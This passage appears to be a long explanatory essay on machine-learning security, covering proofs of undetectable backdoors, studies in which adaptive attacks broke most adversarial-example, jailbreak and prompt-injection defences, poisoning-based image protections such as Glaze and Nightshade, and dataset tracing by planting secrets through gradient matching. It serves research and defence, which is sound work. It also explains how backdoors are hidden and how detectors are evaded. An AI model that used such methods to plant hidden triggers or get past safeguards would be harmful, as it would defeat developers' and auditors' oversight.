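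The result depends on how much the bank can see. If the bank can only send the model inputs and read its answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient test will find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

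If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks, with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights between input and output. For these networks, no efficient test (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size) can do more than negligibly better than guessing. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For one type of network, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the other type, the problem is to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to one another in a random graph.

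These results are strong, but they apply only to a dishonest trainer. In the second case, the company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Someone who posts poisoned documents on the web cannot control those numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably remain detectable.

An undetectable backdoor may also be of little use to the attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based version, people without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does. The key therefore adds almost nothing to what an attacker could do without it.

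Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, and it works in deep networks. The owner can change an input greatly while barely changing the model's output, which could help someone slip a very different item past a system that looks for matches. Other people cannot efficiently find such pairs of inputs, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The guarantee against detection is also stronger, because it holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. This is possible because clean models of the same kind contain such pairs too, and a dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing where some of them are.

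The guarantee covers networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses the input. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Even then, a test may do better than guessing. On a scale from 0 to 1, its advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring some smaller factors, where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. That limit is too high to guarantee much secrecy, and Bogdanov and colleagues left an exact estimate for future work.

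An honest developer can use the same backdoor to prove that they trained the model. Only the trainer knows the secret, so revealing it serves as proof, which anyone can check by running the model on two inputs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) contains a related theorem that every learning task allows at least one of three things: a hidden mark of ownership, a defence against deceptive inputs, or an attack that carries over from one model to another.

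Researchers have tried to extend these guarantees to models that people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the clean models in that proof must also contain scrambled programs. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues proved a guarantee for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers and urged defenders to work on neutralising backdoors without finding them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor that defences failed to find in experiments, but says a full proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has.

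For ordinary language models, these proofs are therefore a reason to distrust a clean scanner result, but they do not show that scanners must fail. They also provide little evidence about whether publication helps attackers. A limit on detection exists whether or not anyone writes about it, and defenders who know about it can stop relying on detection alone.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

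Some of the same researchers have worked on the alternative. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there were none. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a few sums an attacker has chosen. To add x and y safely, you can add a random number to x, subtract the same number from y and ask the calculator for the total. You repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer. The attacker cannot know which sums you will ask for, so the few corrupted ones are unlikely to change the result.

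They proved that similar methods work when the correct answers closely follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear function or a polynomial. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, lists as an open question whether language has enough structure of this kind.

Neutralising harmful inputs may be possible even where detecting them is not. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies such inputs when they are sent to a finished model. It finds that the two kinds of defence are equivalent for classifiers, but proves that for one generative task a defender can neutralise the inputs and cannot detect them. The proof covers only that task, but it shows that defence is sometimes possible without detection.

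### Catching the trigger when it appears

A defender can also wait until the model is in use and check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach as a game. The attacker chooses a clean model and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean model on at most a small share, ε, of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which after inspecting as much of the model as it likes.

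The random choice of trigger is essential. Without it, the attacker could take two models that differ on a single input and call either one clean, and the defender would have no basis for telling which one has the backdoor.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with near certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For neural networks, it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

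The defender's winning strategy is to train several new models on small samples of the suspect model's own answers. Because the samples are small, most contain no input on which the backdoored and clean models give different answers, so the new models tend to behave like the clean one. The defender takes their majority answer on the input in question and raises an alarm if it differs from the suspect model's.

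The proof limits the defender's chance of error to about 1.5% for a VC dimension of one billion and a backdoor that affects one input in a trillion, if enough models vote. But each new model would need about 200 billion examples, and the training method in the proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run this defence as it stands.

When the defender has to be efficient, the outcome depends on the type of model. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models from examples, an efficient defence exists too. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve an unusually long series of questions, so the defender only needs to count the questions. For general circuits, which can express almost anything a neural network can, Christiano and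 colleagues proved that an attacker can insert backdoors that an efficient defender detects no better than by guessing, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling exist.

The positive results also overstate how well defenders would do in practice, because real attackers usually choose their own triggers, as Hu and colleagues did for their agent backdoor.

The proof for circuits still leaves the defender an opportunity, because the attacker uses a secret key to build the backdoored model, and anyone who has the key can easily recognise the trigger. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) concludes that studying the training data and watching the model during training may be very productive. An auditor inside the developer can do this, but an outsider with only the finished weights can't.

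Customers who don't trust a developer could instead demand a cryptographic proof of honest training. Alam and Saalmann note that such a proof still takes too much computation for large models and would not stop data poisoning, because a developer can train honestly on data that someone else has poisoned.

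## Does the side that moves last win?

Both camps appeal to the order of moves. Anthropic argues that poisoning favours defence because the poisoner acts first and the developer can respond. People who expect attackers to gain more point out that developers also have to commit, for example by deploying a detector, and that attackers can then design something to get past it.

The side that moves last has an advantage when it can see the other side's choice and respond to it. In a simple game, the first player picks heads or tails, and the second player wins by matching the choice. If the second player can see the choice, they win every time. If the first player tosses a coin and hides the result, the second player wins half the time.

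In real security, the outcome depends on more than who moves last. Suppose the first player picks one of 100 options, and the second player can't see the choice but can keep guessing and learns whether each guess is right. The second player wins 1% of the time with one guess, 25% of the time with 25 different guesses, and always with 100, which fits Swire's point that secrecy loses value against repeated attempts. Some choices also have no good reply. Most burglars can do nothing about a bank's strong vault, even though they can see it. A player who has to move first should look for the option whose best reply does the least damage.

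### The record of broken defences

Research on adversarial examples has tested this for about a decade. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat that looks unchanged to a person but that a classifier labels as a truck. The defender moves first by settling on a model or a detector, and the attacker then chooses the input. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

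Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attack not designed to evade them. Another caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. Once the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded, and the attacker had to alter the pictures only about 10% more than with no detector.

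A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made it hard for standard attacks to find changes to an image that would fool the model, but such changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. The tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and got past every one without needing new tools, cutting accuracy well below what the original papers had reported. Designers had commonly tested their defence with an attack that beat an earlier one, without adapting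 the attack to their own. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the designers before publishing, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat all 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. On a selection of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every case.

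| Study | Type of defence | Tested | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Detectors of altered images | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues | Protected image classifiers | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Protected classifiers | 13 | 13, at least partly |
| Nasr and colleagues | Protection for language models | 12 | 12, fully or substantially |

That makes 42 of 44 defences, but an ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often. The researchers chose which defences to test, and Athalye and colleagues left out two that came with mathematical proofs. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four studies, so the record mostly reflects what a small group of experts can do. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail at all.

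In most of these tests the attackers knew how the defence worked, but hiding it would have helped less than the coin game suggests. MELON, one of the defences for language models, runs the model twice on the same material, replacing the user's task with a harmless one the second time. It raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. Nasr and colleagues got past it 76% of the time without using any knowledge of its design, and 95% with full knowledge. Carlini and Wagner also evaded detectors without having their exact settings, by practising on similar ones they had trained themselves. An attacker who can keep trying, or who can build something similar to practise on, may not need to see the real defence.

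### What defenders gained

Researchers defending image models learned to use adaptive testing, in which attacks are designed to beat the specific defense. When they moved to language models, most went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues judged that this left evaluation in a worse state than a decade earlier. By May 2026, however, *Revisiting JBShield* described adaptive testing as a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models.

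The other gain was adversarial training. Both of the defences that survived in Athalye and colleagues' study were forms of it. During training, the developer repeatedly searches for the small change to each example that would do the most harm, and adjusts the model to cope with it. In symbols, the developer looks for

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an input, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's weights, δ is any change within an agreed size, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's best reply. The developer still moves first, but chooses the weights for which that reply does the least damage.

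The results are useful but modest. The stronger of the two surviving models correctly classified 47% of a standard set of small images under attack, whereas an ordinary model gets about 95% right when the images are unaltered. Athalye and colleagues add that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. The search for the worst change also has to continue throughout training, because a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may resist little else. Against MetaSecAlign, a language model trained on examples of prompt injection, 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive ones.

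Robustness is still poor in 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of detectors for Google's Gemini models, calls adversarial examples a "foundational and unsolved problem". *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On a small open-weight model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

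More capable AI models are also better attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), models resisted fewer prompt injections as the attacking model became stronger, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But attackers are still held back when they can make only a few queries. With 25 queries to the defending model, an adaptive attacker from the same study found a working injection in only six of 80 scenarios, compared with two for an existing attack.

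At least one recent defence has held. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A separate check in ordinary program code, applied to each response before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Having specific secrets to search for presumably helped, and most harmful answers are harder to recognise.

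### Photographs that have to fool every future model

Poisoning reverses the order. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied tools that people use to protect their privacy by poisoning their own photographs, altering them slightly before posting them online. If a company collects these photographs and trains a face recognition model on them, the model should fail to recognise the same people in ordinary pictures, such as security camera images.

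When users altered all their online photographs with one of two such tools, Fawkes or LowKey, an ordinary model failed to identify them 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. But both tools were public, so the company could run them on other people's photographs and train a model to recognize people despite the alterations. With that model, the error rate for protected users fell to the average for everyone else. The company could also train a detector that found 99.8% of the altered photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were altered.

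A company that knew nothing about the tools could defeat them by waiting for newer face recognition models. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against a model from March 2021 that nobody had trained to resist it. LowKey worked against that model but failed against one that the researchers had adapted from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model.

Updating Fawkes did little to help people who had already posted photographs. When all of a user's photographs carried the new version's alteration, the model it was designed to fool made errors 100% of the time. When half carried the old alteration and half the new one, the error rate was only 6%. Even a single unaltered photograph online could undo much of the protection.

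Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that an arms race is impossible, because the company can apply each new method to old photographs and a face changes slowly. A model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. They left open whether a tool could do better by altering each user's photographs in secret, random ways, but noted that even this would not stop a company from waiting for a better method. Their tests used tidy collections of celebrity photographs with one protected user at a time, which probably made the company's task easier, but the argument about waiting doesn't depend on those conditions.

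The conclusion applies less well to someone who plants a backdoor. Altered photographs have to keep working for years, against every model that anyone trains. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year (an invented figure) that a new model will defeat the alterations. The protection then has an 11% chance of lasting ten years. A backdoor needs to work in just one model, and only for as long as the attack takes. With the same 20% yearly chance of discovery, it would have an 80% chance of lasting a year. A developer who finds it after the attack can replace the model but can't undo the harm already done.

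The poisoner doesn't always move first, either. Someone who plants poisoned data today moves before researchers who invent a detector next year, but after those who have already published one. Nasr and colleagues note that published defences against poisoning and backdoors have often failed in the same way as the others. The claim that poisoning favours defence is therefore strongest for developers who can check their data and models with methods that the poisoner could not have tested against.

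### The dispute over Glaze and Nightshade

Artists have tried the same kind of protection against image generators. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in March 2023, alters a picture slightly so that a model fine-tuned on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage the model. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on particular prompts, so that a model might draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. People had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

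Glaze's designers knew that artists have to move first. *Glaze* (2023) calls being "future-proof" an inherent challenge for any such system, and accepts that people can still imitate an artist from older, unprotected pictures. The first dispute was over IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze's alterations. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team objected that the evaluation of IMPRESS relied on automatic scores and that the method worked poorly on contemporary artists.

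Hönig, Rando and colleagues answered both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). For each of five historical and five contemporary artists, they protected 18 pictures with Glaze or one of two similar tools, then trained a model on them to imitate the artist. People compared these imitations with others based on unprotected pictures. They would prefer the imitations based on protected pictures about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

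With the best removal method, people typically preferred the imitation of protected art about 40% of the time or more for all three tools, and the rate was nearly the same for historical and contemporary artists. Even with no attempt at removal, people preferred the imitation of Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, although the designers' own results implied at most 10%. The results probably differed because Hönig and colleagues used slightly different training software, which no artist can control. The judges were online workers because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that showed the tools' limits.

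The Glaze team confirmed that the best removal method significantly affected the first version of their tool and somewhat affected the second. They released version 2.1 in response, and pointed out that removal also destroys detail, especially in faces and textured art. They disagreed more strongly with the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none. They argued that antivirus programs and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them, and that artists will update their tools and "re-glaze their images as needed".

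The comparison with antivirus software is only partly right, because an antivirus update protects the computer it runs on, while an update to Glaze does nothing for a picture that someone has already copied. Hönig and colleagues made this point about version 2.1, and *GLEAN* (2024) soon reported promising results in removing that version's alterations too. Still, many artists have to show their work to earn a living. If they would publish anyway, weak protection somewhat reduces the quality of their images and may deter a few imitators. It is more likely to harm people who trust the tool and post things they would otherwise have kept offline.

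Nightshade's designers had a different answer, because they wanted to discourage companies from taking pictures without permission. Shawn Shan, the lead author, told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that the artists "also win" if companies detect the poisoned pictures and leave them out of training. The artists had originally asked for their pictures to be left out.

That holds only if companies discard the pictures they detect. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that companies could clean them instead. In tests, its system recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, flagged no clean ones by mistake, and removed the poison so that the pictures were fit for training again. It learned to recognise the alterations from examples made with the public tools, much as the company in the face recognition study could. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need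 To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary picture-editing models can now defeat this kind of protection, and that better ones may make the problem worse.

Publishing these attacks probably helped artists more than it helped companies. Hönig and colleagues used tools that were available before the protections were released, so even an unskilled imitator could have bypassed the protections from the start. Artists had no easy way to find this out. The finding was discouraging, but they can now take it into account when deciding what to post.

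### Which commitments can change

The photographers and artists lost because they could not take back what they had published. Other commitments are easier to revise:

| Commitment | Can its owner change it? | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Text or pictures published online | Not in copies that others have made | Anyone who trains a model on them |
| Released model weights | Not in copies that others have downloaded | Attackers and auditors |
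| A detector on a company's own servers | Yes, at any time | Attackers, until the next update |
| A private training process | Yes, before the next model | Poisoners, who can rarely see it |

Once a model's weights are released, the developer's safeguards have to withstand every attack that anyone later invents, so attackers have the last move against them. Auditors have the last move against a backdoor in the same weights if they keep looking, because the backdoor has to escape every later scanner.

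A private training process puts the developer in the strongest position, because poisoners get so little feedback. The advantage lasts only until training ends.

When a company runs its own detector, neither side has the last move. Attackers find a way past it, the company replaces it, and the attackers start again. If attackers need *a* days to beat each version and the company then needs *c* days to notice and replace it, a working attack exists for *c*/(*a* + *c*) of the time. If *a* is 10 and *c* is 30, that is 75%. If the company cuts its time to five days, the share falls to a third. A publication that halved both of the original times would leave the share at 75%, so publishing reduces the exposure only if it shortens the company's time by a larger percentage than the attackers'.

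## Who holds the secret when data is poisoned?

Someone who publishes data can keep secret what they put in it. This secrecy helps an attacker who plants a backdoor, and it also helps a data owner check whether a company trained a model on their data. Researchers call this check dataset ownership verification.

Planting false entries to detect copying is older than AI. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the examples of an invented name in a dictionary and a street that exists only on one map. A rival who copied the map would copy the street too. A model doesn't display its training data, so a copyright owner has to infer from its behaviour whether their text was used. The paper's traps were fictitious passages added to real documents. CPG, an Imperial College London research group that includes some of the paper's authors, reports that the traps worked in a model with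 1.3 billion parameters where existing methods had failed.

### Why the secret should be random

A simpler check, called membership inference, tests whether the owner's text is unusually predictable to a model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this can't serve as proof, because nobody knows how predictable the text would be to a model that wasn't trained on it. To find out, the owner would have to retrain the model without the text, but outsiders have neither the rest of the data nor the money. Comparing the text with newer writing doesn't solve the problem, since an article from 2023 may be less predictable than one from 2016 only because it describes different events.

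Random choice avoids this difficulty. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article. It later ranks all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them after that article. If the model never trained on the article's number, the chance that it ranks in the top *k* is at most *k* divided by a billion, so a top-1,000 rank would have at most a one-in-a-million chance. This calculation works for any model, as long as the newspaper chose the number at random and nothing in the model's training depended on the choice.

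### Teaching a model something it never reads

A developer can still find such a number in the data, or stop the model from repeating memorised text. *Winter Soldier* avoids both defences by leaving Alice's secret prompt and response out of the data.

The method is called gradient matching. Training on a text shifts the model's weights slightly in some direction. Alice works out which way her secret would shift them, then looks for other texts that shift them in nearly the same direction. Training on those texts moves the model towards encoding the secret, even though the secret itself is never in the training data.

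Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) introduced the method for images in *Data Taggants*, naming it after the markers that people add to materials to trace them. Their secrets were images of random noise, each paired with a random label. They slightly altered ordinary pictures in the dataset so that a model trained on it would give the noise images those labels.

### The test

Alice draws each token of her secret response at random from the *V* tokens in the model's vocabulary. At each position, she looks at the model's ℓ most likely next tokens. An innocent model may strongly prefer some tokens to others, but Alice's choice had nothing to do with those preferences, so her token is among the top ℓ with probability ℓ/*V*. The number of matches, *M*, then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. With *n* secret tokens in total, the chance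 of at least *m* matches is

P(M ≥ m) = sum over j from m to n of C(n, j) × (ℓ/V)^j × (1 − ℓ/V)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of n.

If Alice can see the top 20 guesses and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the chance per token is 20/50,000, or 0.0004:

| Result | Chance with an innocent model |
|---|---|
| At least 1 match in 20 tokens | 0.8% |
| At least 2 matches in 20 tokens | about 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
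| At least 3 matches in 20 tokens | about 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 matches in 5 tokens | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

One match is weak evidence, but two are already hard to explain as luck.

Alice also has to account for how many models she tests. If she checks 1,000 innocent models and accuses any with two matches, she has about a 3% chance of making at least one false accusation. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) treats avoiding false accusations as a basic requirement for any such mark. A match shows only that the marked text reached the model. Bob may have got it from someone else who copied Alice's dataset.

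### How well the marks worked

Bouaziz and colleagues trained language models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model, that was under 500,000 tokens, about as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. They planted four secrets, each with a five-token response. A model not trained on the poisoned data would have had a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of matching the responses as well as the largest model did. In the worked example above, about 17 matches out of 20 would be equally unlikely. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

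Alice needs a model that shows her its most likely tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues point out that OpenAI's interface could show up to 20. If a company reveals only the text its model writes, she can still run the test with ℓ = 1. A single match would then have a 1-in-50,000 chance of being a coincidence, but it would be harder to get the model to rank her token first.

Alice also has to train her own language model to design the poisoned texts, and a larger one works better. When Bob's model had 135 million parameters, the chance of an innocent match was about 8 × 10⁻⁴ if Alice used a model of the same size, and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ if she used one with 1.4 billion parameters. A large publisher could afford the larger model more easily than a single author could. The experiments stopped after pretraining, so it is unclear whether the secrets would survive later training.

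Detection in the picture experiments depended heavily on guessing Bob's methods correctly. The researchers altered 0.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, and used ten secret images. A secret label counts as a match if the model places it among its top ten, which an innocent model has a 1% chance of doing for each image. When Alice and Bob used the same kind of model and training, the labels matched 87.5% of the time on average. An innocent model would have about a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of matching nine out of ten. When Bob used a model from a different family and prepared the pictures differently, only about one label in ten matched, and an innocent model has almost a 10% chance of matching at least one.

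Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2025) got similar results with sound recordings in *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification*. They altered 1% of the data and reached probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁵, though Bob's model always had the same design as Alice's. Probabilities this low protect innocent developers from false accusations, but they do not measure how often Alice would catch a guilty one.

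### Planting a secret and searching for one

Alice can run her test with a handful of queries. Someone guessing her 256-token prompt would face 50,000^256 possibilities, or about 10^1203. A good search method doesn't have to guess blindly, but it still starts with far less information than she has. Secrecy protects an attacker's trigger in the same way. It therefore favours whoever planted the secret, which is the data owner in tracing and the attacker in backdoor attacks.

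Two random tokens among the model's top 20 predictions are enough for Alice, but an attacker usually wants the model to carry out a particular action from start to finish. An effect strong enough for tracing may therefore be much too weak for an attack. Bouaziz and colleagues planted only harmless responses, but they warn that others could use the method to plant harmful behaviour.

The secret is also easier to hide than the texts that teach it to the model. The poisoned texts in *Winter Soldier* look like jumbled words, and a standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality. Bob could throw them all away without learning what they were for. Altered pictures are harder to spot. Three methods for detecting poisoned data flagged the marked pictures in *Data Taggants* about as often as they flagged pictures in general. One flagged 6.9% of the marked pictures and 7.7% of the whole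 dataset.

### Removing and forging marks

A determined opponent may still defeat a mark that survives filtering. In *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) evaded all 11 of the verification methods they tested on image classifiers, and concluded that weaker tests had given researchers a false sense of security. Marks are therefore more likely to expose a company that is careless about where its data comes from than one that expects to be checked.

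An accused developer can also forge a mark of its own. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, studied older marks for pictures, which use a visible or faint pattern to make a model give a chosen label. The accused developer first finds the marked pictures in the published dataset, with 90% to 100% accuracy in their tests. It then trains a small program to produce a different pattern that has the same effect on its model. For all six marking methods they tried, the forged pattern passed the statistical test about as well as the original. For one mark, the forged pattern worked 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the original.

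The forgery creates doubt about who marked the data, but it doesn't show that the developer is innocent, because a model trained on clean data responds to neither pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that owners register a hash of the mark before they release the dataset. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the mark but lets the owner prove later that they chose it before the release. Few owners do this, because of the cost and complexity.

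Random responses need the same precaution, for a simpler reason. Anyone can give a finished model a random prompt, write down the reply and claim that it was their secret. They would get five matches out of five, but the figure of 10⁻¹⁷ would be meaningless because they chose the response after seeing the model. Registration would prevent this if the registry also limits how many secrets each person can enter. Otherwise, someone could register 100,000 responses of 20 tokens each and expect about three to get two matches from an innocent model.

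### When an owner's mark looks like an attack

A detector cannot identify why someone altered the data. *PuzzleMark* (2026), a study of marks in code datasets, describes a detector that looks for unnatural code to find backdoors and also finds marks that owners planted. Better detection of poison therefore helps an auditor inside a company that wants clean data, but makes it harder for data owners to trace the use of their data.

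*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) proposes that people who poison data for harmless reasons should also add a watermark to disclose it. The paper counts Glaze and Nightshade among these harmless uses. In its example, Alice's company releases dashboard-camera pictures altered so that models learn little from them. Bob's research laboratory signs an agreement and receives a secret key that lets it detect the watermark and remove the poison. Chad downloads the pictures without permission and has no key.

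The key is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. Bob multiplies each value by its number and adds up the results, and a marked picture gives a higher total. How much of the picture has to carry the mark depends on who adds it. If a third party adds the mark after the poison, a marked picture will score higher than an unmarked one with probability of at least 1 − 2ω when

q > (1/ε) × √(2d × ln(1/ω))

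Here *d* is the number of colour values, *q* is how many of them carry the mark, ε is the largest change allowed to any value on a scale from 0 to 1, and ω is the error allowance. If the same person designs the mark and the poison, they can keep them in separate parts of the picture, and the requirement becomes

q > (2/ε²) × ln(1/ω)

A 224 by 224 pixel picture has about 150,000 colour values. With ε at 16/255 and ω at 1%, the mark needs about 19,000 of them in the first case and about 2,300 in the second. But a mark that takes up too much of the picture leaves too little room for the poison.

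The proposal could prevent disputes between people who already trust each other. It gives much less protection against attackers, who have no reason to declare their poison, so an unmarked dataset may still be dangerous. The key can also leak. Zhu, Yu and Gao suggest changing it every month, but this, like updating Glaze, does not protect copies already downloaded.

### The dispute over "positive" backdoors

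Model owners also use this mechanism, and some researchers call the results "positive backdoors". Li and Kim (2026) argue in *Retire the “Positive Backdoor” Label* that the name implies safety that nobody has demonstrated. They tested three examples on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, checking among other things whether each one worked, survived further training and resisted attack.

Instructional Fingerprinting is the technique closest to Alice's method. A developer trains a model to answer a secret prompt with an identifying phrase. If someone else adapts the model and releases it as their own, the developer can use the prompt to recognise it. The fingerprint still worked every time after further training, even when Li and Kim first removed the 20% of the weights that mattered least.

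The fingerprint was much harder to keep secret. When the model generated text from an empty prompt, the phrase appeared 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.05% in the original study. At that rate, someone who generates 500 texts has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. When prompts copied the secret prompt's format but contained a random secret, the phrase appeared about half the time. An outsider may therefore find this fingerprint with little searching. *Winter Soldier* shows no such leaks in its examples of ordinary and random prompts, but it does not measure how often they happen.

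The other two examples had different weaknesses. SudoLM is meant to make a model withhold specialist knowledge from anyone without a password, but a jailbreak got past the version that restricted medical knowledge 46% of the time. SafeTrigger protects a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company trains the model to behave safely whenever a secret prompt is present, then adds that prompt to every conversation. A customer who trained in a competing trigger raised the success rate of harmful requests from 5.5% to almost 19%.

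Li and Kim consider several replies to their position. Some people think backdoors are inherently malicious and nobody should use them for protection. Others would rely on cryptography and ordinary access controls instead. Li and Kim accept that these controls can give stronger guarantees, but expect people to use triggers anyway because they are easy to add and need few resources. They want developers to treat every trigger-based protection as insecure until it has passed thorough tests.

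Their results support that demand better than they support the new name they propose, "secret alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means making a model behave as people intend, so the new name may sound as reassuring as the old one. Their more useful finding is that a simple link between one prompt and one phrase, like Alice's mark, lasts well, while a backdoor triggered by a question's topic fails more often.

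Fingerprints also have some of the same problems as marks in data. A thief can add a second fingerprint and claim to own the model. A central registry could settle the dispute, but it might leak the secrets. Once an owner reveals a fingerprint to prove a claim, others can recognise it and try to remove it. Alice has the same problem, although she could plant several secrets and reveal them one at a time.

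### A marked post in a real dispute

The discussion site Reddit used a much simpler mark in October 2025, when it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three companies that collect data from the web. Reddit (2025) said in its complaint that it had caught Perplexity with "the digital equivalent of marked bills". Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025) reports that, according to the lawsuit, Reddit created a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and the post's content appeared in Perplexity's search results within hours.

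If Reddit's account is right, this is good evidence that Perplexity got the post through Google, because the post was nowhere else. It isn't evidence of training, because a search company can fetch a page and use it in an answer without changing its model, and a few hours would be very little time to train a new one. PPC Land's *perplexity denies training ai models as cloudflare documents stealth crawlers* reports that Perplexity says it has never trained AI models on content. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* reports that Perplexity also called the lawsuit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI.

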